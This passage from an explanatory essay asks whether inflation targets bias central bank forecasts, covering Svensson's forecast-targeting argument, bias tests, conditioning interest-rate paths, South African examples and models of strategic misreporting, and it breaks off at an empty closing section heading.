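# Do inflation targets make central bank forecasts less objective?

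## Inflation targets, official forecasts and the complaint about them

An inflation target is a rate of inflation, often 2% a year, that a central bank has publicly committed to deliver. A central bank is the public institution that sets a country's short-term interest rate, its main tool for raising or lowering inflation. Central banks with a target also publish inflation forecasts, usually every quarter, so they are predicting something they are supposed to steer. Critics complain that the forecasts drift towards the target because policy requires it. Defenders reply that a competent central bank should expect to hit its target.

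An objective forecast states the forecaster's best estimate, given their information and stated assumptions. An inflation forecast made in 2021 could be objective and still badly wrong because the forecaster did not foresee a war in Ukraine.

### Where the targets came from

Formal inflation targeting began in New Zealand. In *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand*, McDermott and Williams (2018), writing from inside the country's central bank, recount that annual inflation had run at around 10 to 15% since the early 1970s, and that governments trying to lower it had backed off once output and jobs began to suffer. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, in force from February 1990, gave the bank independence in running monetary policy and a single objective, stable prices. It also made the governor personally accountable, with dismissal as a possible penalty. A separate agreement between the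 governor and the finance minister set the inflation target at 0 to 2%.

Quartz, a news site, reported that Don Brash, the governor, and his staff put the bias in New Zealand's price figures at about 0.75 of a percentage point, rounded it up to 1, and arrived at an inflation ceiling of 2%. One colleague conceded that this "wasn't ruthlessly scientific". Brash then toured the country telling farmers and Rotary clubs to plan around the figure.

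The touring was part of the policy because if firms and workers believe that the bank will hit its target, they set prices and wages to match, which makes the target easier to hit. Economists call the degree to which the public believes the bank will hit its target "credibility", and they say expectations are "anchored" when they stay near the target even while actual inflation moves.

Canada followed in 1991. The United Kingdom adopted a target in October 1992, a few weeks after sterling left the European exchange-rate mechanism. Ministers continued to set interest rates until 1997, when the government gave that power to the Bank of England and its new Monetary Policy Committee (MPC). The European Central Bank (ECB), which has run policy for the euro area since 1999, first defined price stability as inflation below 2%. In 2003 it reworded its aim as "below, but close to, 2%". It kept that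 wording until July 2021, when it adopted a 2% target and said that inflation above or below the target was equally undesirable.

The United States came last, in January 2012, when the Federal Reserve (2012) announced a longer-run inflation goal of 2%, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Ben Bernanke, then chairman, told reporters the same day not to read the statement as a change in how the Fed conducted policy (Federal Reserve, *Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference*, 2012). Outsiders had long assumed that the Fed had some such number in mind. *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting* (Goodhart and Pradhan, 2023) dates its inflation targeting from the second quarter of 2003, almost nine years before the announcement. Comparing the Fed's forecasts before and after it had a target therefore requires choosing a start date.

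### Why policy needs a forecast

When a central bank raises its interest rate, the immediate effect on inflation is very small. The rise feeds into mortgages and business loans over some months, and households and firms then spend less. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so the first effect is on output, and firms that are short of orders hold back on price rises only later. As a rule of thumb, the whole process takes about two years, though this varies. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) presents some evidence that the rate rises after 2021 worked faster than earlier ones.

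Because of this lag, a bank that reacted only to current inflation would always be late, so it has to forecast inflation for the time when its decision takes effect. Charles Goodhart, who joined the MPC at its creation in 1997, soon concluded that its basic task was to set interest rates so that inflation would be back at target by the end of the forecast period, generally two years ahead. Christainsen argued in *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets* that long and variable lags likewise put forecasts at the centre of the New Zealand central bank's decisions. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks, and the most disputed horizon is about two years, when policy takes effect.

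Binder and Sekkel (2023) open their survey, *Central Bank Forecasting*, with two reasons that Axel Weber, then president of Germany's Bundesbank, gave for why central bankers care about forecasting. One was that monetary policy takes effect with a lag. The other was that publishing a forecast helps to anchor the expectations of firms and households, which makes the bank more effective. The forecaster's best guess serves the first purpose well, but a number close to the target may serve the second better, whether or not it is the best guess. Much of the suspicion about official forecasts starts from this possibility.

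### Who makes the forecasts

Central banks usually speak of projections, meaning forecasts based on stated assumptions. The most important assumptions are the paths of interest rates, oil prices and exchange rates, known as conditioning paths. A projection can be objective even if the bank does not expect the interest-rate path it assumes, provided the bank says so. The three big banks differ in the interest-rate path they assume and in whose forecast they publish.

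The Federal Reserve has two sets of forecasts. Economists on the staff of its Board of Governors write one before each of the eight yearly meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. The Fed keeps this document, formerly called the Greenbook and now the Tealbook, confidential for five years. The other set is public. Since 2007 the officials who attend the FOMC have each submitted projections every quarter, and the Fed releases the median and the spread in its Summary of Economic Projections. Each official's projections assume the interest rates he or she considers appropriate. There are normally 19 submissions. In June 2026 there were 18, according to The FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, because the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, did not submit any. He opened a review of the Fed's communications at the same time, as Saphir (2026) reported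 for Reuters in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*.

ECB staff produce the bank's published projections, alone in March and September and with the national central banks of the euro area in June and December. They take the path of interest rates from financial markets. The Governing Council, which decides policy, uses the projections without endorsing them and makes none of its own.

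The Bank of England, by contrast, long published the MPC's own forecast, the committee's "best collective judgement", and the public never saw any separate staff view. The headline version assumes the interest rates that markets expect, and a second version has assumed constant rates. Following a review by Bernanke in 2024, staff now propose a projection, and a majority of the MPC has to agree only that it is a reasonable baseline. Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that people who follow the Bank closely are still debating whether the staff should have sole responsibility for the forecast.

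Under these arrangements, outside researchers who wait five years can compare what the Fed's staff told the policymakers with what the policymakers told the public, but they cannot make that comparison for the Bank of England.

### Errors, bias and the standard test

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecaster underpredicted inflation. British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. Bank staff later fed the actual path of energy prices into the 2021 models and found that it accounted for about half of the gap. Goodhart and Pradhan avoid the word "error" for such gaps, because the original forecast may have been the best possible at the time.

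One error, however large, says little about objectivity. Bias does: it is a forecast error that does not average out to zero. The standard test for it, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz published in 1969, is a regression of outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + e

Here e is the part of the outcome that the forecast does not explain. If forecasts are unbiased, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, so inflation averages 3% when the forecast is 3%. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, inflation averages half a percentage point above the forecast, whatever the forecast is.

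Suppose a bank pulls its published forecast halfway towards a 2% target. When its economists expect 4% it publishes 3%, and when they expect 1% it publishes 1.5%. If the economists are right on average, the regression will have an intercept of −2 and a slope of 2. A pull towards the target therefore produces a slope above 1, but an honest forecaster who overestimates how quickly inflation returns to 2% will produce the same numbers.

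The average error in this example can also be zero, if high and low inflation are equally common. The bias is state-dependent, meaning that its sign changes with conditions when the bank made the forecast. The Fed staff's inflation forecasts have shown a similar pattern, for other reasons. Early studies found no significant bias in them because the errors cancelled out over the full sample. Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, whose work Binder and Sekkel summarise, later showed that the staff had predicted too little inflation in the 1970s, amid oil shocks, and too much in the 1980s, while the Fed was forcing inflation down.

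Forecasts two years ahead are also especially hard to evaluate, because their errors come in streaks. One unforeseen shock can spoil up to eight quarterly forecasts in a row, so twenty years of data contain far fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests.

The other difficulty is that the forecasts barely move. Goodhart and Pradhan found that two-year forecasts at the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England were mostly so close to target that they were almost constant. If the forecast is always 2%, the regression cannot separate the intercept from the slope, since a = 0 with b = 1 fits exactly as well as a = 2 with b = 0. Goodhart and Pradhan therefore dropped the intercept and tested only whether the slope was 1. But when the forecast is always 2%, that slope is average inflation divided by 2. Average inflation of 1.5% gives a slope of 0.75, and average inflation of 2% gives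 a slope of 1, however little the forecasters knew. The test then measures how close policy kept average inflation to target. Binder and Sekkel similarly think that central banks' good record in forecasting inflation is probably due in part to their success in keeping it near target.

### The complaint and the defence

The complaint arises because official forecasts tend to show inflation returning to target, even when it is high now. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Personal Consumption Expenditures Inflation Rate* gives Fed officials' median projections from June 2026 as 3.6% for 2026, 2.3% for 2027 and 2.0% for 2028. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projects that inflation will rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027 and then start to fall back towards 2%. Critics explain this pattern in three quite different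 ways, and people who argue about it often switch between them.

The most serious charge is that officials shade their forecasts, meaning that they knowingly publish a figure other than their best estimate to serve a policy purpose, such as keeping the public's expectations calm. Goodhart and Pradhan call this the "fake news" theory and dismiss it. They argue that hundreds of experts have worked on these banks' forecasts over decades, in countries with a free press, and that a leak would have ruined the bank concerned. Goodhart adds that he saw no conscious deception while he was at the Bank of England.

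That is a good argument against a conspiracy, but a weaker one against small adjustments that everyone involved regards as normal. Alan Taylor, a current member of the MPC, describes some in his June 2026 speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He says that when inflation on the market's interest-rate path strayed too far from target, the committee at times added a sizeable judgement to the forecast to signal where policy should go. More recently, he argues, market rates were so high that inflation should have ended up below 2%. The published forecasts still had it at or near 2%, which made sense only if demand was going to strengthen for some unexplained reason. It did not, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the errors were all in the same direction. Taylor blames the framework and accuses nobody of dishonesty. Whether the adjustments count as shading depends on whether the members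 believed the adjusted numbers, which the forecasts alone cannot show.

A milder charge is that officials deceive themselves, believing the forecasts they publish because they have too much faith in their own policy or in the public's trust that inflation will return to 2%. Goodhart and Pradhan tend to favor this explanation for the calmer years. If they are right, the confidential forecasts should be as wrong as the published ones, whereas deliberate shading of the published forecasts would make the two differ.

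On the remaining account, the figure is a statement of intent rather than a prediction. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, read the Fed's projections for two and three years ahead this way. This could be true without anyone lying or being deluded. The problem would be the label, because a reader who takes the number for an estimate learns only that officials still want 2%. The Fed's instructions give this reading some support. Officials are told to assume appropriate policy, which more or less means assuming that inflation reaches the level they want.

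The defence is that an honest and competent central bank would normally publish a two-year forecast at or near 2%. Its interest rate moves inflation within about two years, so if it expected to miss its target two years ahead, it should already have changed the rate.

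## Why an honest forecast can equal the target

The Swedish economist Lars Svensson, later a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, put the defence into a formal model in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1996). Because policy works with a lag and other events intervene, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the bank chose the right interest rate. Svensson proposed that the bank aim at its own forecast, raising its rate if forecast inflation is above target at the horizon where policy takes effect and cutting it if forecast inflation is below. Economists call this inflation forecast targeting. Mervyn King of the Bank of England had described much the same practice in 1994, with a two-year horizon.

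### How policy puts the target into the forecast

In Svensson's model, a rate change always affects output after one year and inflation after two. The bank's only goal is to keep inflation close to target, and its loss is the square of the gap between inflation and the target.

This year's interest rate cannot affect inflation this year or next, so the bank can choose it for its effect two years ahead and leave the year after that to next year's decision. The best rate makes the two-year forecast equal the target. Inflation two years later then differs from the target only because of shocks that arrive after the decision. If the bank is competent, these forecast errors average zero.

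In this model, current inflation and output determine the interest rate rather than the two-year forecast. When news points to higher inflation, the bank raises the rate enough to keep the forecast at 2%.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the target is 2% and a shock would take inflation to 4% in two years if the bank did nothing. Policy offsets a share c of the gap between the two figures, so the honest forecast is:

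forecast = 4 − c × (4 − 2)

With c = 0.5 the forecast is 3%, and with c = 1 it is 2%. Two teams of economists with the same data and model could publish these two forecasts without either team shading its number, because they expect different policies. When c is 1, the size of the shock doesn't affect the forecast, which is 2% whether inflation would otherwise have been 4% or 7%.

The value of c depends on how much power the bank has over inflation within two years and how willing it is to use that power. In Svensson's basic model, the bank can bring inflation to target within two years and has no reason to move more slowly, so c is 1. If the bank also cares about steady output, it should close only part of the gap each year, and the more it cares about output, the more slowly it should go. For example, if the target is 2%, forecast inflation is 3% one year ahead, and the bank leaves half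 of the remaining gap each year, its forecast is 2.5% for the second year and 2.25% for the third. In *Inflation Targeting*, Svensson (1998) found that uncertainty about the model and a dislike of abrupt rate changes also call for a slower return to target. His argument therefore supports a forecast that moves toward the target, but it supports one exactly on target at two years only if the bank cares about little besides inflation or faces small shocks.

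### Testing a forecast that never changes

When c is always 1, the two-year forecast is constant, so the standard regression can't estimate a slope. The fit is also zero, meaning the forecasts explain none of the variation in inflation.

In Svensson's model, forecasters who know everything there is to know at the time still get a zero fit, because the bank has already used that knowledge to set its rate and only surprises push inflation off target. Similarly, someone who predicts 20 degrees every evening in a house with a good thermostat will be right on average but explain none of the small fluctuations around 20. A lazy forecaster who wrote 2% every quarter without looking at the data would also score zero, as would a dishonest one who wrote 2% while expecting 3%. A zero fit therefore can't show whether forecasters are well informed, lazy or dishonest.

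Real forecasts do vary a little around the target, but this helps the test only slightly. If shocks typically push inflation one percentage point away from the forecast, and honest forecasts typically vary by a tenth of a point around the target, the forecasts would explain about 1% of the variation in inflation. With twenty years of quarterly forecasts, the slope from regressing inflation on the forecast would have a standard error of about 1.1, even if every error were independent. The true slope is 1, but estimates from about −1 to 3 would not be surprising. A bank that pulled its forecasts halfway to target would have a true slope of 2, which the test could not distinguish from 1.

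Another test works even when the forecast is constant. If the errors come only from later surprises, nothing the bank knew on the forecast date should predict them. Suppose inflation usually ended up above 2% when it had been high on the forecast date, and below 2% when it had been low. Then 2% was not the best available estimate, and the bank was either responding too weakly or overestimating the effect of its response. The test can detect this because conditions on the forecast date still vary, but it cannot show whether the bank believed its forecast.

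Goodhart and Pradhan also use two simpler tests. They question a bank's forecasting skill if inflation ends up more than 2 percentage points from the forecast, and its policy if inflation ends up more than 2 points from the target. They note that the two tests are the same when the forecast equals the target, so one cannot tell from a large miss whether the economists or the rate-setters were at fault.

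Svensson recommended that outsiders use private forecasts to monitor central banks, but private forecasters also expect the bank to respond to shocks. If they forecast 2% inflation because they trust the bank to deliver it, their agreement with the official forecast adds little evidence that the official forecast is objective.

### Which interest rates the forecast assumes

The argument so far applies to a forecast that assumes the interest rates the bank intends to set. Many published forecasts assume different rates, which changes how to interpret a miss.

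In the earlier example, inflation would reach 4% without a policy response. Suppose the bank plans rate rises that would offset the whole gap, while financial markets expect only enough to offset half. Assuming constant interest rates, the bank's economists would forecast 4%. They would forecast 3% on the path markets expect and 2% on the bank's own plan. The same economists could honestly make all three forecasts.

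The Bank of England assumed constant interest rates in its forecasts until November 2004, according to Goodhart and Lim (2011), in *Interest Rate Forecasts*. On that assumption, a two-year inflation forecast above target means that the current rate is too low to bring inflation back to target, so there is a reason to raise it. But the committee itself may not expect rates to stay constant. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, points out that the assumption is least realistic when the economy is in distress, which is when people most need a reliable forecast.

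The Bank of England then switched to the interest rate path that markets expect, which the ECB also uses. A forecast above target on that path means the bank thinks the rates investors expect are too low, and a forecast below target means it thinks they are too high. This lets the bank hint at its intentions without announcing a plan. But investors are often wrong. Coroneo notes that in 2010 and 2011 they expected the Bank of England to tighten policy and it did not, and that more recently they kept expecting looser policy than it delivered.

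This weakens the defence for banks that base their forecasts on market rates. However competent such a bank is, its honest forecast will equal the target only if investors have roughly guessed the rates that the bank thinks necessary. This may happen often if investors understand the bank well, and Svensson treats a systematic discrepancy as a symptom of a credibility problem.

The case that an honest forecast can equal the target is strongest when the bank bases its forecast on its own projected interest-rate path. New Zealand's central bank began publishing such a path in 2000, and Coroneo lists Canada, Norway and Sweden among the countries whose central banks also let the model's interest rate respond to the economy. If a bank with a 2% target forecasts 3% inflation two years ahead on its own path, it admits that it expects to miss the target and does not plan to do more about it. A forecast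 of 2% is therefore close to automatic, and the new information is in the interest-rate path.

Banks that avoid publishing an interest rate path worry that the public will take it as a promise. They also cannot predict their own decisions far ahead. Goodhart and Lim examined 28 quarterly sets of forecasts that New Zealand's central bank made of its own policy rate between 2000 and 2006. The forecasts were excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the one after and useless beyond that. Five quarters ahead, the slope in the standard regression was 0.09, and the regression explained none of the variation. British market forecasts were also useless beyond two quarters.

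This need not undermine a two-year inflation forecast that depends on a path for interest rates. If a bank succeeds in moving its rate to cancel shocks, the rate will be unpredictable but inflation will be predictable. It is more troubling that the rate forecasts were too low while rates were rising and too high while they were falling. These errors nearly cancelled out over the whole cycle, but within each phase the forecasters underestimated how far rates would have to move.

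The Fed's published projections use a variant of the bank's own path. Each official assumes "appropriate monetary policy", which the Fed defines as the future path of policy that the official thinks most likely to produce the best outcomes for employment and inflation, as he or she interprets the Fed's legal mandate. Each of the 19 officials can therefore assume a different path. An official who expects to be outvoted still assumes his or her preferred rates, and can honestly project 2% while expecting the Fed to miss it. The median inflation projection need not match any single path, including the one the committee goes on to follow. When the median is above 2% for next year and at 2% the year after, as in June 2026, most officials think a faster return would be impossible or too harmful.

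### A forecast that did not match the decision

Loewald (2020), in *Why quarterly projection model is just part of monetary policy moves*, explains that South Africa's central bank adopted its main model in 2017, when it began aiming for 4.5% inflation, the midpoint of its 3–6% target range. The bank could give the model an explicit 4.5% target and publish the policy-rate path that would achieve it. Loewald calls the model one tool among others, and the committee that sets the actual rate is free to ignore the model's path.

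Codera's *SARB policy communication and forecast bias*, a post on a South African analytics firm's blog, objects to the result. The South African Reserve Bank's committee had just raised its rate to 7%, but the accompanying inflation forecast assumed a rate of 6.3% at the end of the year. The forecast was therefore based on looser policy than the bank was running.

The bank's documents confirm the mismatch, though this example probably exaggerates it. The South African Reserve Bank's November *Statement of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2022) reports the rise to 7% and explains that the forecast uses the model's path. But an "end of period" rate in the bank's tables is the average for the last quarter, and the rise took effect only on 25 November. The actual average for that quarter was 6.54%. If Codera's 6.3% was a quarterly average, the like-for-like gap was about a quarter of a percentage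 point.

The mismatch in May 2023 was larger and easier to verify. The South African Reserve Bank's Monetary Policy Committee voted unanimously that month to raise the repo rate from 7.75% to 8.25% (South African Reserve Bank, *Statement of the Monetary Policy Committee*, 2023). The forecast published with the decision assumed an average of 7.63% in the last quarter of the year, which was below even the old rate (South African Reserve Bank, *Summary tables of quarterly projection model projections*, 2023). The rate was still 8.25% in November (SAnews, *Repo rate remains unchanged at 8.25%*), so policy ended the year about 0.6 percentage points tighter than the forecast had assumed.

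The same tables show an example of forecast targeting. Between the March and May meetings, bad news led the bank to raise its inflation forecast for 2024 from 4.9% to 5.1%, and the interest rate it assumed for the end of 2023 from 7.13% to 7.63%. Its inflation forecast for 2025 stayed at 4.5%.

The bank disclosed its interest-rate assumption in each statement and described the path as "a broad policy guide", so 4.5% may well have been its economists' best estimate of inflation given that path. It did not take account of the committee's actual decision. In the bank's own model, a higher rate than the one on the path should have produced lower inflation. Loewald and Morar (2025, *South African Reserve Bank*), both economists at the bank, accept this, and attribute 2024's lower-than-forecast inflation partly to policy and partly to a stronger rand, cheaper oil, subdued labour costs and more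 slack in the economy. A bias test that did not adjust for the interest-rate path would attribute some effects of the committee's choices to forecaster bias.

The mismatch has since shrunk. In the May 2026 forecast, the path peaks at 7.11%, close to the actual rate of 7% (South African Reserve Bank, 2026).

### When the defence fails

The defence holds only if the central bank is able and willing to bring inflation back to target within the forecast period. It may be unable to do so, most clearly when its interest rate is near zero, because it cannot cut far below zero without people switching to cash. Suppose the bank's rate is 1%, inflation is heading for 0.5%, and returning inflation to 2% would take a cut of three percentage points. If each point of cuts has the same effect, cutting to zero closes a third of the gap, and the honest forecast is 1%. The bank can honestly publish 2% only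 if it expects other tools, such as buying bonds or promising low rates for longer, to close the rest.

The years from 2011 to 2019 are therefore hard for the defenders to explain. Interest rates in the big economies were near their lower limit for much of that time, which left central banks less room to cut, yet Goodhart and Pradhan found that two-year forecasts were closer to target than before the financial crisis. They also found that the banks overestimated how far policy would bring inflation back. They doubt this was because economists had misjudged the direct effect of interest rates on spending, which is among the most studied questions in the field, but they leave open how well bond purchases worked.

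Large supply shocks, such as a jump in energy prices, cause a different problem because some of the extra inflation arrives before any rate change can affect it. The Bank of England's projected peak in mid-2027 falls within that period and is not a sign of incompetence. The honest two-year forecast depends on whether the shock lasts. A single jump in oil prices raises annual inflation for twelve months and then drops out of the figure, so a forecast of 2% may not require a policy response. The danger is that firms and workers respond with further price and wage rises. Loewald and Morar draw the same distinction for South Africa, where the monetary policy committee often ignores temporary shocks and reacts to those that spread.

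If the shock does spread, the bank has to reduce spending in the economy when higher energy prices have already hurt output, so a bank that cares about output will bring inflation down slowly. If forecast inflation is 6% one year ahead and the bank closes half of the gap to its 2% target each year, its forecast for the second year is 4%. A bank that publishes 2% for that year expects the shock to fade by itself or is prepared for a deep fall in output. Its output forecast helps show which. If that forecast shows output barely weakening, the bank is relying on the shock to fade or on the public's trust to hold inflation down.

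The defence also fails when a bank could hit its target but prefers not to. Svensson considered officials who privately want 3% inflation when the official target is 2%. They will set the interest rate so that their true two-year forecast is 3%. A public that knows the model and the data can spot this, and its criticism pushes the forecast back towards 2%. But this works only if the public can see the true forecast or work it out. In a footnote, Svensson concedes that a bank with aims of its own may have an incentive to misrepresent its model and its information. He thought that, in principle, a bank should answer for its forecasts rather than for actual inflation, which also depends on luck. Until outsiders could verify those forecasts, though, he preferred to base any penalties on actual inflation.

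## Why a central bank might publish a forecast it does not believe

Svensson worried that a bank might misreport its forecast because it secretly wanted more inflation than its official target allowed. A bank that sincerely wants 2% inflation can also gain from misreporting, because people's expectations help determine inflation. Firms that expect 4% inflation raise their prices to keep pace, and their workers ask for matching pay rises. If a low forecast persuades them to hold back, the bank can bring inflation down with a smaller rise in interest rates and a smaller loss of output.

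### What the bank stands to gain

Gomez-Barrero and Parra-Polanía (2014), in *Central Bank Strategic Forecasting*, put this temptation into a formal model. Parra-Polania (2012), in *Transparency*, works through a closely related one step by step. The bank wants inflation at its aim and output at its normal level, and inflation follows this rule:

inflation = expected inflation + output gap + cost shock

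The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and the bank controls it through interest rates. A cost shock, such as a jump in energy prices, adds to inflation regardless of what people expect. In each period the bank publishes a forecast, then firms and workers form their expectations, and then the bank sets its interest rate. When it publishes, the bank knows more than the public about the coming cost shock. It also knows its short-run inflation goal, which may differ from the long-run target.

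Suppose the aim is 2%, the bank cares equally about inflation and output, and it learns that a cost shock of one percentage point is on the way. The model then gives these results:

| What the bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an honest forecast | 3% | 3% | −1% |
| Publishes nothing | 2% | 2.5% | −0.5% |
| Persuades the public to expect 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

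An honest forecast gives the worst result. Once firms hear about the shock, they raise prices in anticipation, so the bank faces both the shock and higher expectations. If it publishes nothing, it faces only the shock. If it can make the public expect 1% inflation, the low expectations cancel the shock, and the bank hits its aim without any loss of output. Earlier economists had shown that a bank might mislead the public if it wanted to push output above its normal level. The bank in Parra-Polania's model doesn't want to do this, and misreports only to keep the economy steady.

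An honest forecast works better when the public is unsure of the bank's aim, because that uncertainty also destabilises the economy. Parra-Polania finds that the bank does best when it is open about its aim and vague about cost shocks.

The most useful false forecast in the example is 1%, which is below the 2% target. A bank that only moved its forecast towards the target would publish a figure between 3% and 2%. So the model gives a reason for a bank to misreport, but the false forecasts it produces differ from the ones critics complain about.

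### Whether the public would believe it

Firms that understood the bank's motive would not believe the 1% forecast. They would assume the true forecast was higher, so the bank would have to announce an even lower number, and firms would correct for that too. Parra-Polania proves that this process never settles if everyone is fully rational and the bank is free to misreport, so there is no equilibrium in which the public learns anything from the bank's announcements.

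Limiting the bank to a few possible announcements doesn't help much. It can keep the bank honest if the nearest false forecast is too far from the honest one to be useful. In the example, the honest forecast is 3%, and the bank would prefer to announce it only if the next lower option were −1% or less.

Central banks do publish forecasts and people use them, so something presumably limits the misreporting. Gomez-Barrero and Parra-Polanía add a reputational penalty that rises with the gap between announced and actual inflation. If the bank gives this penalty the same weight as its other two concerns and the public believes the forecast, the bank announces 1.5% inflation, delivers 2%, and accepts output half a percent below normal. If the penalty has three times the weight, the bank announces 1.75%. Parra-Polanía is not satisfied with this fix, because the model assumes the penalty without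 explaining why the public would impose it.

The temptation to publish a false forecast also depends on the horizon. The bank knows little about shocks in the distant future, so it has few to offset. It knows a lot about the next quarter, but firms and workers have already formed most of the expectations that matter, so a false forecast would achieve little. The temptation is strongest in between, when the bank can see a shock coming and the public can still change its plans.

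### What the forecast errors show

If a bank misreports in this way, it will publish low forecasts when inflation is about to exceed them and high forecasts when inflation is about to fall short of them. Its forecasts and forecast errors will therefore be negatively correlated, most strongly at intermediate horizons. In the model, honest forecasts have no such correlation.

Gomez-Barrero and Parra-Polanía tested this on the inflation forecasts of Brazil, Canada, England, Iceland, New Zealand and Sweden, and judged the results consistent with strategic forecasting. Parra-Polania ran the same kind of test on England, New Zealand, Sweden and Hungary, and found these correlations between forecast and error:

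| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | −0.38 | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.74 | −0.67 |
| Hungary | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| New Zealand | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Sweden | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Every correlation is negative, and in three of the four countries the correlations are strongest at the middle forecast horizons. Sweden's are too weak to rule out chance. Gómez Barrero and Parra Polanía, in *Transparencia de los Bancos Centrales*, called an early version of the test very preliminary. It pooled the forecasts of Canada, the Czech Republic, England, Hungary, Sweden and Switzerland. The slope in the standard regression was 0.99 one quarter ahead, 0.59 at three quarters, −0.26 at six and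 0.82 at eight.

These results are weaker evidence of deception than they look, because an honest forecaster with little skill would produce them too. If forecasts vary half as much as inflation and are unrelated to it, the correlation between forecast and error is −0.45, simply because the error is the outcome minus the forecast. Honest forecasting can also explain why the results depend on the horizon. Forecasters are skilful one quarter ahead. Two years ahead, their forecasts hardly move from the target, so there is little variation to correlate with the errors. At horizons in between, forecasts still vary considerably but may not predict much.

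Another explanation for the Bank of England's figures is that its forecasts did not assume the interest rates it planned to set. A forecast above target gave it a reason to set higher rates than the forecast assumed, and inflation then tended to come in lower than forecast. This would make forecasts and errors negatively correlated even without misreporting. The samples are also small. England has only 26 forecasts for six quarters ahead, and because their periods overlap, they amount to four or five separate tests.

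As the example in the first section showed, a bank that pulls its forecasts halfway to target gets a slope above 1, and hence a positive correlation between forecasts and errors. These tests found a negative correlation. If they do detect strategic behaviour, it is the kind that pushes forecasts past the target, so they don't support the claim that banks pull forecasts towards it.

### When people disagree about the economy

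Sylvérie Herbert's Banque de France working paper *State-dependent Central Bank Communication with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2022) more naturally explains a pull from both sides. It studies a bank that wants people to be more optimistic than they would be on their own, because their spending and investment benefit others. The bank chooses a rule that links its announcements to the true state of the economy, and people know the rule and interpret the announcements accordingly.

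Such a rule can influence firms even when they know about it. Suppose firms think there is a 30% chance that the economy is healthy, and will invest only if the chance is at least 50%. The bank commits to announcing good news whenever the economy is healthy and three times out of seven when it is weak. A firm that hears good news can work out that the chance of a healthy economy is now 50%, so it invests. Good news comes 60% of the time, so firms invest twice as often as they would if the bank always told the truth. Firms' beliefs are right on average, but the bank has withheld information that would have discouraged investment.

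In this illustration all firms start with the same belief, and the bank never hides good news. Herbert (2024) explains in her slides that when people start with different beliefs, the bank never reveals the state of the economy with full precision, even when the state is good. The bank sounds too optimistic in recessions and too cautious in booms.

Her slides also quote Andy Haldane of the Bank of England, who told the *Financial Times* in 2017 that full openness during the financial crisis would have made things "a lot, lot worse". His remark shows that senior officials do consider how candour affects the public. But he was defending silence about a danger, which is less serious than publishing a forecast one does not believe.

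Herbert's model concerns economic conditions in general, so it implies a bias in inflation forecasts only if inflation is low in recessions and high in booms. During an energy shock, when output is weak and inflation is high, a bank that wanted to sound optimistic would have to forecast higher output and lower inflation than it expected. The model also assumes that the bank sticks to its rule. Once firms trust good news, the bank is tempted to announce it more often than the rule allows, which brings back Parra-Polania's problem.

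### When one kind of error costs more

A central bank that dreads being caught out by high inflation may prefer a forecast that is a little too high on average. Similarly, people with a plane to catch leave home earlier than the average journey time requires, because arriving late is worse than arriving early. Economists call this an asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction is worse for the forecaster than an equal error in the other.

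Suppose each point by which a central bank underpredicts inflation is twice as harmful as each point by which it overpredicts. Raising the forecast slightly then reduces the harm if inflation ends up above it, and increases the harm by half as much if inflation ends up below it. Expected harm is therefore lowest when inflation has a one-in-three chance of exceeding the forecast. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the bank's preferred forecast is about 0.43 points above the average outcome.

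Carlos Capistrán (2008) explained bias in the Fed's inflation forecasts by arguing that a central bank that worries more about inflation above target than below it will overpredict inflation. *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2024) summarises this account but rejects it for the ECB, because the ECB has tended to predict too little inflation when inflation is already high.

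The objection applies to any claim that forecasts drift towards a target. In the example, the forecast is 0.43 points too high whether current inflation is 1% or 4%. A more uncertain outlook widens the gap but doesn't change its direction. A pull towards a 2% target would make the forecast too high when inflation is 1% and too low when it is 4%. Asymmetric loss could produce that pattern only if the bank's preferences reversed each time inflation crossed the target, which would amount to the same thing as a pull towards the target.

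*Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts* (Frenkel, Jung and Rülke, 2022) compared more than 2,200 interest-rate projections from the central banks of the Czech Republic, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States with actual rates. The projections were too high on average, and the gap grew with the forecast horizon. In New Zealand it was about half a percentage point at twelve months and 0.8 points at eighteen. This pattern would arise if the banks considered it worse to project rates too low than too high, because they would then shift their projections further upward as uncertainty increased with the horizon.

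Frenkel and colleagues conclude that the banks treated projecting too high a rate as twice as bad as projecting too low a rate. This is hard to reconcile with the errors, because a bank with that preference would tend to project low, and these banks projected too high on average. Their errors suggest the opposite preference, or no preference, since most forecasters did not foresee the unusually low rates after 2008. Frenkel and colleagues also describe a tendency to underpredict rates before the financial crisis, most clearly in New Zealand, and to overpredict them afterwards, which a constant preference cannot explain. They cite earlier work by Detmers and Nautz, who suggested that New Zealand's central bank used its long-term projections to steady expectations when rates were unusually high or low.

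### Central bankers in the laboratory

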